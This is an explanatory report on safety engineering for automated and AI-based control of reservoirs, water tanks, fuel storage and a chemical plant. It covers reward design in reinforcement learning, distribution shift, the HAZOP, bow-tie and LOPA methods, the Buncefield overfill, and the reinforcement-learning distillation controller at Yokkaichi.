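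Training starts with a neural network that makes poor choices. An algorithm runs it through simulated years, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the network to make the releases that earned more reward more likely, repeating this until the total stops improving. Salaorni and colleagues trained their network on 52 years of records and tested it on the next 13. The learned policy avoided overflows much more effectively than four simple rules, which included releasing a random amount and following recent demand. They did not compare it with the lake's human operators, although the operators' decisions could be reconstructed from the records. They also warn that a policy that scores well in the simulator may not perform as well at a real site.

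### How training can produce a dangerous policy

The weights in the reward determine which risks the policy takes. For example, a reward might contain only DamEnv's shortage and overflow penalties, both weighted 1. When a storm may be coming, the policy can release 20 million cubic metres to make room. If it does and the storm misses, water users later go short by that amount, equal to 231 cubic metres a second for one day, so the penalty is 231. If the policy keeps the water and the storm arrives, the reservoir overflows for a day and the penalty is 1. To maximise this reward, the policy should release early only if the chance of the storm arriving is above 99.6%.

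To make the policy release water early when the chance of a storm is 10%, a designer has to raise the overflow weight to about 2,080. Even then, the penalty is the same whether the water is one centimetre or one metre above the threshold, so once an overflow is certain, making it shallower does not reduce that day's penalty.

Users of DamEnv set the weights, and the weights used for the published results evidently did not cause this failure at Lake Como. A different reservoir would need different weights. Adding electricity generation to the reward favours keeping the water high, because each cubic metre generates more power when it falls further. The policy receives that reward every day, while the flood penalty may come once in several decades.

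Rare floods are a problem even with good weights. A flood expected once in 100 years has a 59% chance of not appearing in 52 years of training data and an 88% chance of not appearing in the 13 test years, so a policy can pass the test without ever being exposed to one. Engineers often design large dams for floods expected once in 1,000 or even 10,000 years. Such a flood would be an extreme distribution shift for the policy.

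DamEnv's policy also receives no rainfall forecast and no measurement of inflow. Its inputs are the same on any two days with the same level, recent demand and date, even if a storm is about to hit on one of them, so at best it can learn to keep some room free in the wet season. A daily decision is reasonable for Lake Como, which covers 146 square kilometres and would rise about 60 cm in a day with a surplus inflow of 1,000 cubic metres a second, but the reservoir in the earlier example would be full long before the next decision.

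The simulator also makes the outlet release as much water as it can once the lake passes its maximum level, whatever the policy's output. The simulation therefore never includes a gate that stays shut in a flood. A real dam may lack this protection, so anyone using the policy there would have to build it separately, as an interlock that works without the policy.

### Testing learned controllers on shifted demand

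*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how learned controllers behave when conditions change, using a simulation of water tanks on the roofs of tall buildings. A dam failure is far more serious than the failure of an 80-cubic-metre rooftop tank, but reservoirs and tanks obey the same water balance.

Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on water use in four student residences and tested it on a year of data for 20 buildings, which they derived from two other residences. Each hour, the controller decided how much water to pump up to a tank. It had to keep the tank about half full so that water was available for firefighting, and to pump when electricity was cheap and clean.

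Their safety limit compared the controller under test with a trusted conventional one:

total risk so far ≤ (1 + λ) × the trusted controller's total risk so far

Risk grew with the square of how far the tank was from half full, and with the square of the electricity used. The tolerance, λ, limits how much risk is allowed beyond the trusted controller's, so λ = 0.4 allows 40% more. On ordinary test data, the plain neural network often exceeded the limit, even with a generous tolerance. A reinforcement-learning controller trained to respect the limit on average exceeded it less often, but still at a high rate. Only LAOC, the method Yang and colleagues propose, never exceeded it.

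They then created a distribution shift by adding random noise to the water demand, with a standard deviation of 30% of the highest demand. For this test they reported each controller's worst risk relative to a reference (lower is safer) instead of how often it broke the limit.

| Controller | Worst risk ratio, ordinary demand | Worst risk ratio, shifted demand |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted conventional controller | 2.04 | 4.09 |
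| Plain neural network | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Reinforcement learning with a limit on average risk | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Neural-network forecast feeding an optimiser | 6.19 | 41.2 |
| Fixed mix, 20% network and 80% conventional | 2.44 | 3.32 |
| LAOC with λ = 0.4 | 2.76 | 4.36 |

Of the designs, the forecast-and-optimiser combination is the most like AI release advice, and it got worse by far the most. Its forecasts had an average error of 5% of the largest possible value. A small change in average accuracy can greatly change the result on the worst day. When Yang and colleagues gave the optimiser artificial forecasts with a 3% error, its worst ratio on ordinary demand was 2.52 instead of 6.19.

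LAOC runs the neural network alongside a simulated copy of the trusted controller. Every hour it takes these steps:

1. It works out what the trusted controller would have done so far, and how much risk that would have built up.
2. It checks whether the network's proposed action would keep the real total within the limit, with some allowance held back for later hours.
3. If so, it carries out the proposal. If not, it substitutes a safe action close to the proposal or between the proposal and the trusted controller's choice.

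The allowance grows with the difference between the real tank and the simulated one, so LAOC can always return to the trusted controller's behaviour without breaking the limit. In the ordinary test, LAOC with λ = 0.4 cut energy costs by about 6% compared with the trusted controller, while the plain network cut them by 16%.

The guarantee is mathematically proven for any demand and any network, however bad, but it depends on several assumptions. LAOC must receive the true water level and an accurate model of how pumping changes it. Small changes in the level or the action must have only a limited effect on the next level. Risk must also rise smoothly as the tank's level moves away from its target. Dams do not fit this last assumption, because the harm changes abruptly when water passes the crest. Designers could approximate this change with a very steep curve, but the allowance would then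 grow so large that LAOC could hardly use the network.

LAOC's guarantee also limits risk only relative to the trusted controller. When demand shifted, that controller's worst ratio doubled, and the permitted risk rose with it. Because the limit applies to a running total, a cautious start allows one very risky hour later. A dam would therefore still need a fixed maximum water level. The fixed mix had no guarantee, but its worst ratio was lower than LAOC's in both tests.

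Engineers can also contain a learned controller by limiting what it can change. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Park and Kim, 2026) simulates a pumped-storage plant in which a conventional controller moves the guide vanes, the adjustable blades that regulate the flow. The learned policy can change only the pump's speed, within a range that the conventional controller can always compensate for. Under the most demanding schedule, the policy reduced an index of wear by up to about 56% compared with a fixed-speed pump. The design protects the plant's power commitment to the grid, so a plant like Taum Sauk would still need a separate high-water stop.

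### HAZOP and bow-tie analysis

Engineers look for such gaps before an accident using established methods such as the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which Imperial Chemical Industries developed in the 1960s for chemical plants. The team examines a system one signal at a time, combining each signal with guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS and REVERSE. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist.

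Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, applied it to a generic hydropower plant with a conventional controller. They chose the loop that opens and closes the spillway gate: a level sensor, a controller, a gate motor and an operator's screen. They examined five signals and found 18 deviations:

- The measured water level can be missing, too high, too low or erratic.
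- The set point can be missing, too high or too low, or the operator can change the wrong setting.
- The command to the gate can be missing, too large, too small or reversed.
- The gate can stay still, move only partly, or open further or less than ordered.
- The status display can go blank or show something false.

The study lists dirt, drift and a damaged sensor as causes of a water-level reading that is too low. This error keeps the gates closed when they should open. The safeguards are maintenance, manual inspection and a backup high-level alarm.

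AI release advice adds a new signal to this loop. A HAZOP row for it, using the reservoir from the earlier example, could look like this:

| HAZOP column | AI release advice |
|---|---|
| Signal and guide word | Recommended release, LESS |
| Deviation | The AI recommends 500 cubic metres a second when it takes 1,500 to stop the water rising |
| Possible causes | Rainfall forecast too low; storm unlike the training data; level gauge reads low; reward undervalues floods |
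| Consequence | Operators leave the gates as they are, and the reservoir fills in 5.6 hours instead of 18.5 |
| Safeguards | Inflow calculated from the rising level; second forecast; fixed minimum release at high water; separate high-water alarm |

The closest row in the study covers a command that opens the gate too little. One of its safeguards compares the gate's actual position with the command, but this would not catch bad advice, because the gate would be where the operator wanted it. Using the guide words also requires knowing the intended value, and nobody knows the right release until the flood has passed. The team therefore has to compare the advice with something measurable, such as the inflow calculated from the water level.

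HAZOP treats every row separately, so it can miss safeguards that fail together. A bow-tie diagram shows the safeguards in one picture. The "top event" in the centre is the moment when control is lost but the worst harm has not yet happened. The left side shows possible causes and the barriers meant to prevent the event, and the right side shows consequences and the barriers that limit the damage.

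Frempong-Kore and colleagues chose loss of spillway gate control as their top event. Their preventive barriers include duplicate sensors, backup power, mechanical interlocks and formal control of software changes. The barriers that act after control is lost include independent high-water alarms, manual operation at the gate, a backup gate or auxiliary spillway, and flood warnings downstream. The severity of the outcome also depends on the river. In April 2025, intruders opened gates at Norway's Lake Risevatnet dam, and about 7,200 cubic metres of water escaped in four hours, an average of half a cubic metre a second. The river was well below flood level, and nobody was hurt.

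A bow-tie diagram draws the barriers as separate boxes, which can hide common-cause failures. According to the study, several barriers may use the same network, and extreme weather can disable several at once. The AI row has the same weakness. The safeguards that use the measured level still work if the rainfall forecast is too low, but if the level gauge reads low, the inflow calculation and the minimum-release rule both fail, and the AI receives the same false reading. The high-water alarm then helps only if it has its own sensor.

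The study examines a control loop without AI and covers only one part of the plant. It does not estimate how likely each deviation is or how much protection each barrier gives, so it cannot show whether a set of barriers is enough. STPA, another hazard analysis method, starts from unsafe control actions instead of individual deviations.

### An outside inspection of a hydropower AI

Third-party checks of AI at hydropower plants have begun with a less dangerous task, monitoring turbine wear. In July 2026, the testing company TRUSTIFAI and the inspection group TÜV AUSTRIA finished inspecting a system made by Global Hydro. Sound sensors on the outside of the turbine casing pick up vibrations, and a trained model estimates how much sediment in the water is wearing down the turbine.

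According to International Water Power's *TRUSTIFAI completes AI inspection of Global Hydro sediment monitoring system* (2026), the inspectors assessed the system's technical performance, data quality and governance, how its scope was defined, how it fits into plant operations, and plans for human oversight and reducing risk. The system makes recommendations but does not control equipment. It flags uncertain predictions and switches to a fallback mode when data are missing or faulty. The article gives no error rates or pass marks.

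An AI that advises on water releases would need harder tests than one that monitors wear, including simulated floods larger than any in its training data. A wear monitor can stop giving advice until its sensors recover, but a reservoir keeps filling while its AI is offline, so operators also need a release rule that works without the AI.

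## Buncefield, 2005: a fuel tank overflows, burns and pollutes groundwater

Three days before the dam at Taum Sauk failed, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The petrol formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, and the fire lasted five days. Fuel and firefighting foam seeped into the chalk below, a source of drinking water. The depot used no AI. Its level gauge, alarms and automatic shut-off switch all failed to stop the filling.

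The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency investigated for more than four years. Together they regulate major-hazard sites in England as the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority, and they published their full account, *Buncefield*, under that name in 2011, after the criminal trials.

### From a stuck gauge to an explosion

Tank 912 could hold six million litres. It belonged to a joint venture between Total and Chevron, and Total's staff ran the site. On the evening of 10 December 2005, the tank began to receive unleaded petrol by pipeline at about 550 cubic metres an hour. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the level on the control-room screen stopped rising although the tank was still filling. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the same reading, so none of them could sound.

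The supervisors relied on these alarms to know when to act. Their only screen could show just one tank in full at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of open windows. They could not see the flow rate in the pipeline, which another site controlled. The screen had a red "stop" button, but nobody had ever connected it. To stop the delivery by hand, they would have had to telephone another terminal or reach an emergency call point on the neighbouring site.

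The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board calculated in 2006 that petrol began to spill from the top of the tank at about 05:20, but the 2011 account puts the overflow at 05:37 or shortly before. The falling petrol mixed with air, and because there was no wind, the vapour collected near the ground and spread until it was about 360 metres across. Shortly before 06:00, the flow into the tank rose to about 900 cubic metres an hour, and the supervisors did not know.

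Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the mist and alerted staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance by regulators, industry and trade unions, gives a figure of about 400,000 litres (300 tonnes). The two sources estimate different starting times for the overflow, and the difference in volume is about what the pipeline would have delivered between those times.

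The explosion injured 43 people but killed nobody, partly because the industrial estate next door was almost empty early on a Sunday. The fire spread to 23 large tanks. No hazard assessment of the depot would have predicted such a violent explosion, according to HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*.

### The missing padlock

The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank came back into use after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and at other times called in Motherwell Control Systems, the maintenance contractor. The gauge worked when the engineer left but then stuck again, which points to an underlying fault that nobody had found (Howard, 2013, *The Buncefield Incident*). Staff did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

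The high-level switch was independent of the gauge. A lid floated on the petrol inside the tank, and if it rose too far it would lift a weight hanging from the switch. The switch would then sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. To test the switch, staff raised a lever, which simulated lifting the weight. Afterwards they had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there.

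The padlock was essential because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect low levels as well. In a tank that needed only high-level protection, lowering the lever disabled the switch. TAV did not explain this to Motherwell, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was meant to deter tampering and installed the switch without it. After a routine test, the lever could be left in the lower position or fall into it, disabling the switch even though the test had shown that the alarm circuit worked. TAV later added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

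The tank had lacked a working switch before. Staff knew in early April 2004 that the previous switch had failed, but they kept using the tank until Motherwell fitted the new one on 1 July. A busy petrol tank nearby had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

As at Taum Sauk, software could have caught the bad reading by comparing it with other data. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm if the reading stayed the same while fuel was flowing in, but the depot had not upgraded.

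### Where the fuel and firewater went

Smoke from the fire, mainly soot, drifted over southern England and beyond, and satellites photographed the plume. The lasting damage came from the liquids. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, firefighters used 786,000 litres of foam concentrate and 68 million litres of water (enough to fill Tank 912 eleven times), of which 15 million litres were recycled. The Environment Agency put the foam at 680,000 litres, according to the environmental news site edie.

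A bund is a wall around one or more tanks, meant to hold spilled liquid. The concrete at Buncefield mostly withstood the fire, but the joints failed. Three bunds around the joint venture's tanks had no waterstops, strips that seal the joints between concrete slabs, and the heat destroyed the other sealing material. On the British Pipeline Agency's neighbouring site, a bund built in 2002 also lacked waterstops, although its specification required it to hold liquid. Holes left from its construction opened up in the fire. Elsewhere, walls broke where pipes passed through them, probably because the pipes expanded in the heat.

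A bund whose joints had metal waterstops did not leak significantly, even though it was exposed to burning fuel. Before the accident, staff had seen leaks in one of the weaker bunds, but the operator had neither repaired them nor investigated the cause.

Outside the bunds, the site had only drains meant for rainwater and small spills. It had no kerb or boundary wall to keep liquid in, and a power failure stopped the drainage pumps. Fuel, foam and water ran down Cherry Tree Lane and reached a motorway bridge several hundred metres away. Two soakaways, pits that let rainwater drain into the ground, lay in a dip in the lane. Neither operator had identified them before the accident. Investigators later found them full of contaminated liquid, which was draining into the aquifer.

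The clay above the chalk is only 2 to 10 metres thick. The pollutants that got through included benzene and xylene from the fuel and PFOS from the foam. PFOS is toxic, breaks down very slowly and builds up in living things, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate (2020).

Early measurements of PFOS varied widely. The Environment Agency's *Water monitoring results* (2006) lists results from nine monitoring sites in one week of May. Six were below the detection limit of 0.1 micrograms a litre. Two groundwater samples, at 4.58 and 5.9 micrograms, exceeded the drinking-water limit of 3, but further analysis at the site with the higher reading gave 0.20. edie reported that later tests found no evidence of PFOS in tap water. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded in 2011 that the contamination near the site had not affected drinking water, but that pollution remained possible in the long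 term.

Some of the firewater caused a second spill in June 2006. Contractors had taken it away by tanker and stored it around the country because nobody had a ready way to clean so much of it. About 800,000 litres escaped from storage into a sewage works and then into the River Colne, a tributary of the Thames.

Twenty years after the fire, the operator was still monitoring the groundwater. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) describes how contractors removed contaminated soil and installed systems that pump out groundwater and filter it through activated carbon. The work has cost tens of millions of pounds. The agency and HSE are preparing a proposal to restrict PFAS, the group of chemicals that includes PFOS, in firefighting foam.

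*Buncefield safety failings identified* (The Construction Index, 2011) estimates the total cost at £894 million, while the Environment Agency estimates more than £1 billion. Businesses outside the depot claimed about £500 million from insurers, according to Conrad (2008). The five companies convicted, including Total, Motherwell and TAV, paid £9.5 million in fines and costs, about 1% of the estimated total cost.

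### Layer of protection analysis

After the accident, regulators and industry wanted a common way to decide how reliable a tank's overfill protection had to be. They chose layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which estimates how often an accident will get past all the safeguards. The first assessments were due by June 2007, according to UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators. The Process Safety Leadership Group later published detailed guidance. An analysis has four main steps:

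1. The team chooses one harmful outcome, such as petrol from an overfilled tank reaching groundwater.
2. It lists the initiating events that could lead to this outcome and estimates how often each occurs. They can include a stuck gauge, a wrong valve setting or a mistake in working out how much space is left in the tank.
3. For each event, it multiplies that frequency by the chance that the tank is being filled at the time, the failure probability of each protection layer, and the chance that an overflow causes the chosen harm.
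4. It adds up the results and compares the total with a tolerable frequency. If the total is too high, the difference shows how reliable an additional safeguard must be.

A protection layer must be independent and possible to check regularly. It must also detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm therefore counts only as part of a layer that includes the operator who responds and the valve or pump that stops the flow.

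A fuel tank might have the same failure rates as the reactor in the first section. Its control fails once in 10 years, the operator misses one in 10 of those failures, and an independent automatic trip fails one time in 100. If the tank is always filling when the control fails, it overflows once in 10,000 years. With the trip out of action, it overflows once in 100 years, but nobody could tell this from the tank's daily operation.

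| Situation | Overflows a year | One overflow in |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards as assumed | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| Trip out of action for four days a year | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 | about 5,000 years |
| Trip out of action for three months a year | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.26 | about 390 years |
| Trip always out of action | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 | 100 years |
| Operator depends on the failed gauge, trip works | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
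| Operator depends on the failed gauge, trip out of action | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 10 years |

The last row is closest to Buncefield. The three-month row matches the time that Tank 912 went without a working switch in 2004.

The guidance also gives tolerable frequencies for environmental damage. For the worst category, which includes serious groundwater contamination with extensive loss of aquatic life, a frequency above once in 10,000 years is unacceptable, and one below once in a million years is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If every overflow caused damage of this kind, the tank in the example would be at the upper limit with a working trip and a hundred times over it without one.

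Bunds and drains can count as layers of protection against pollution, but they do not prevent a vapour explosion. To reduce the frequency in the example to once in a million years, they could fail in no more than one overflow in 100. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks operators to justify such low figures because bunds have failed in several other incidents. Fire also makes bunds less dependable, since it can destroy their joints while firefighters are adding millions of litres of water.

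### Errors in the analyses

HSE's laboratory checked how companies were using the method. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) looked at 15 analyses from fuel storage sites, reviewed seven in detail, and found that most needed significant improvement.

One analysis multiplied a gauge failure rate of 0.1 a year by a 0.1 chance that the operator would miss the failure, as in the example above. Chambers and colleagues questioned this step. Under the safety standard that British sites follow, an ordinary control system cannot be assumed to have a dangerous failure rate below about 0.1 a year. The Process Safety Leadership Group applies this limit to the whole system, including the operator who controls the filling. If that operator watches the same gauge, the 0.1 already covers both, and the example's answer should be once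 in 1,000 years. The extra factor of ten is justified only if the operator has a separate alarm and enough time to stop the flow.

Other companies counted the same safeguard twice. One, which the review calls Company G, listed failures of the gauge and of the operator watching it as initiating events, then counted the gauge's alarms and the operator's response to them as safeguards. It also cut its risk estimate tenfold because of staff training, a fire alarm and emergency procedures, which Chambers and colleagues said it should not have counted.

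Estimates of human error varied widely. Company A estimated a one in 1,000 chance that an operator would wrongly confirm the level and the space left in the tank, a figure taken from a standard without justification. Company B used a structured method based on conditions at its own site and estimated that staff would miscalculate the space 48 times in 1,000, or about nine times a year over 192 deliveries. The tasks were not identical, but a 48-fold difference in one input changes the result for that initiating event by the same factor.

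Small probabilities can also multiply into implausible results. Company A received 14 ethanol deliveries a year by ship. It assumed a one-in-1,000 chance that a ship carried too much, a one-in-1,000 chance that an outside inspector missed this, and a one-in-10 chance that the tank operator missed it too:

14 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year

That is once in about 700,000 years, before counting any of the protection layers. But the errors may not be independent, because one wrong document could mislead several people. Only one of the analyses tested how much its answer depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one of them.

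### Keeping the numbers true

Even a sound analysis describes the plant only as long as its safeguards work as assumed. An overfill switch may sit unused for years, so staff can discover a fault only by testing it. If hidden faults occur at a steady rate and each test finds and repairs them, then approximately:

average probability of failure on demand = fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

A switch that develops a fault once in 50 years and is tested every year will fail about one time in 100 when it is needed. If it is tested only once every ten years, it will fail about one time in 10. At Buncefield, more frequent testing would not have solved the problem, because the test could leave the switch disabled.

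The assumed frequency of initiating events also needs checking against experience. Fourteen stuck readings in just over three months is a rate of about 50 a year, 500 times the 0.1 a year in the example. Most did not lead to an overflow, but a record of them would have shown that the assumed rate was wrong. Analysts would also need to estimate how often an AI controller makes errors, using evidence from the plant where it runs. These estimates can go out of date when business changes. The amount of fuel passing through the Buncefield terminal had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and staff who fill a tank more often have more chances to make a mistake.

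Under the guidance, large petrol tanks should now have automatic overfill protection, preferably physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The protection must meet at least safety integrity level 1, which means failing no more than one time in 10. The Environment Agency reported in December 2025 that no accident at a site under the major-hazard rules had caused serious environmental damage beyond the site's boundary for 13 years.

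Some safeguards still depend on the ordinary control system, however. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol overfill in equipment that captures fuel vapour at terminals. The overfill protection failed because the control system failed.

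## The reinforcement-learning controller at a Japanese chemical plant

A reinforcement-learning controller has operated two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, an industrial port in central Japan, since January 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials runs the plant, which belonged to JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, supplied the AI. This is probably the best-documented case of closed-loop AI in chemical production, but all the performance figures come from the supplier and the operator.

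### Two valves, several goals

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Butadiene boils at almost the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so the column has to run very steadily to produce it pure. Part of the heat comes from steam and part from waste heat, whose supply varies. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president, adds that rain and daily temperature swings disturb the column.

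Operators want to use as much waste heat as possible and keep the liquid level constant. These goals conflict because extra heat boils off more liquid and lowers the level, and a fluctuating level harms purity. Mistakes can also be dangerous. Butadiene is a flammable gas at room temperature and can cause cancer, and an overfilled column can push liquid into pipes built for vapour.

The one-line rule from the first section moves one valve to close one gap. When that is not enough, engineers often add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to set targets for several such loops at once. In a joint announcement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) says this method copes badly with conditions such as rapid vaporisation and major changes in raw materials. Yokogawa has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the alternative, but its case study *"A world's first" is now routine*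 reports that the plant's own staff had also tried both methods and failed to automate the two valves. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day.

Japan's industry ministry, METI, subsidised a project to automate the task. In METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a collection of such projects, the companies say they were concerned about human error and relying on individual operators' skill.

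### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It is based on KDPP, a method the institute had designed to train robots in few attempts.

The reward and inputs used at Yokkaichi are not in the companies' public accounts, but a laboratory experiment with KDPP shows how the method works. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used three water tanks, each draining into the next. The controller moved a valve above the top tank to hold the bottom tank 30% full. This is difficult because the water takes time to work its way down. Training went as follows:

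1. The controller reads the three tank levels, two flow rates and the valve position.
2. It picks one of five moves: open the valve by 1 or 3 percentage points, close it by 1 or 3, or leave it alone.
3. Two seconds later it receives a reward for the new level, L, in per cent: R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|). This is 3 points at the target and zero when the tank is empty.
4. After 200 moves, the algorithm updates its estimate of how good each situation is, using the rule: value of a situation = highest expected (reward now + γ × value of the next situation). The factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.
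5. It shifts the policy towards moves that lead to higher values, but limits how far the policy can change in one update. This keeps a few unlucky results from ruining what it has already learned.
6. The tank drains and the next trial begins. Training ends after 30 trials, or 6,000 moves, which took about four hours.

The trained controller opened the valve fully at first and began closing it before the water reached the target. The level settled in 82 seconds, compared with 208 under the conventional rule. Takami and colleagues had tuned that rule with a 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. The conventional rule was more accurate once the level had settled, with an average of 29.96%, compared with 31.36% for the trained controller.

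The learned controller worked well only when it read the sensors four times per move. With one reading per move and the same equipment, algorithm and reward, the level averaged 26.6%, give or take 12 points, and never became stable.

The reward treats water levels above and below the target alike. A tank that is 60% full scores zero, the same as an empty one, and the reward has no separate term for overflow. This is harmless with water in a laboratory, but a controller for a vessel of butadiene would need a much larger penalty near the top or a separate limit on the level.

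"Kernel" refers to how the algorithm estimates values. It compares the current situation with those in its training data and gives the most weight to the most similar ones. If the current situation is unlike any of them, the algorithm has little relevant data to base its estimate on, which is another example of the distribution shift problem.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm handles each valve's moves separately. With four valves and five possible moves for each, it evaluates 20 individual moves instead of 625 combinations. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) introduced this version and tested it on a simulated chemical plant. Kanokogi (2022) writes in *Case Study* that the test used four valves and nine sensors and again needed only about 30 trials. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate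 monomer process* (2020) reports that a later variant learned a stable policy on the same process and increased output.

Thirty trials is very few for reinforcement learning, which can take millions, but the number probably leaves out much of the work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which tests its method on the same simulated process, notes that engineers spend much of the set-up time finding workable settings.

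### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa built a simulator of the Yokkaichi column from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it. Engineers then checked the controller's output against past plant data, including periods when problems had occurred, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its live recommendations.

Past data can show whether a recommendation looks sensible, but not what would have happened if someone had followed it, because the recorded levels resulted from the operators' actions. So in the next stage, operators spent six months reviewing the AI's valve settings and typing in those they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa. The companies let the controller move the valves itself only after this stage.

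The controller ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover, and all the product met specification. The companies had defined success as 30 days, and the run ended because the plant was due to shut down for maintenance. Operators were nervous at first, and a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from them asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

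The controller went back into service after the shutdown and ran for most of the following year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The companies' announcement, Yokogawa (2023), reports that the controller ran stably while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The baseline, given in a footnote, is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% does not apply to the whole plant. The announcement gives no amount in tonnes and does not estimate how much a newly designed conventional controller could have saved.

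At Yokogawa's user conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that the controller had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

It is less clear how well the controller works after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's case study says that a new version, with "even higher stability", started in April 2022 after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. These statements could both be true if the announcement refers to a different shutdown or describes the new version as the same model. But if engineers revised the model just after the plant changed, its later performance is weaker evidence of how the original would have performed.

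Mild and freezing weather may both have been within the controller's training distribution. In an interview for Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan said that the developers had included air temperature among the variables. A controller trained across the full range of temperatures would already have encountered conditions like those in both seasons. A stuck level sensor or a blocked pipe would be a harder test.

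Yokogawa has also let FKDPP learn on real equipment, in the air-conditioning system of its own semiconductor factory. The algorithm ran about 20 rounds of trials in one day during a production outage, then kept adjusting its model over the following months. Kanokogi reports a 3.6% saving in gas. A mistake there might spoil some sensors, but in a butadiene column, a controller that keeps learning could drift from the behaviour engineers had checked. Accounts of the Yokkaichi plant describe separate model versions, which suggests that the controller there does not change between updates.

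### Safeguards at Yokkaichi

Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The companies have described the other barriers in general terms but have given few of the details an outside engineer would need to assess them.

| Safeguard | What the companies have said | Details missing from their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Training and checks before use | Simulator, past and live plant data, six months of advisory use | Which equipment faults they simulated, and what counted as a pass |
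| Limits on the AI's commands | Fixed rules restrict its output | The limits themselves, and how often the AI reaches them |
| Alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown | The existing systems stay active | Whether they share sensors with the AI, and how often they have acted since 2022 |
| Operator takeover | Staff can stop the AI and return to normal control; a plan exists for AI malfunctions | The plan, the number of takeovers after the 35-day run, and how staff practise manual control |
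| Seasonal change | No problems over a 40°C range | Level and purity data by season, and behaviour outside that range |

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries, which brings together the Japanese government departments responsible for industry, fire safety and labour, issued guidelines for judging the reliability of AI in plants, along with worked examples. One example is the Yokkaichi system. The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) says that the AI's output must stay within the equipment's safe operating range, and that the developers tested the AI on a year of plant data. A fuller record appeared separately. The summary describes the system as it was in March 2021, when an operator still decided whether to use each setting. Closed-loop control began ten months later, so the summary does not assess it.

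A Yokogawa vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the company had also checked the model against the guidelines. The check was not fully independent, because Kobuchi, who started the project at Yokogawa, and Masutani, the manager who took it up at JSR, had both sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

Fixed limits outside the AI matter because they block bad actions, which a penalty only makes less likely. Gopalakrishnan describes boundaries that the controller learns to respect because it loses points for crossing them. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as still a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. The review *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) also stresses the need to build safety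 constraints into these controllers.

Limiting how far a valve can open or close does not by itself limit the liquid level in the column. Suppose a valve must stay between 40% and 60% open, and at 40% slightly more liquid enters the column than leaves it. If the valve stays at 40% for long enough, the column will overfill even though every command was within the limit. Only a safeguard that measures the level can prevent this.

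Parent company ENEOS and the AI firm Preferred Networks designed another system in the 2021 examples, a controller whose output goes straight to the plant. It has to signal when conditions are outside its training range, and the developers have to keep the rate of missed warnings low. The warning gives operators a reason to step in before the level has moved. The summary doesn't mention this safeguard for Yokkaichi.

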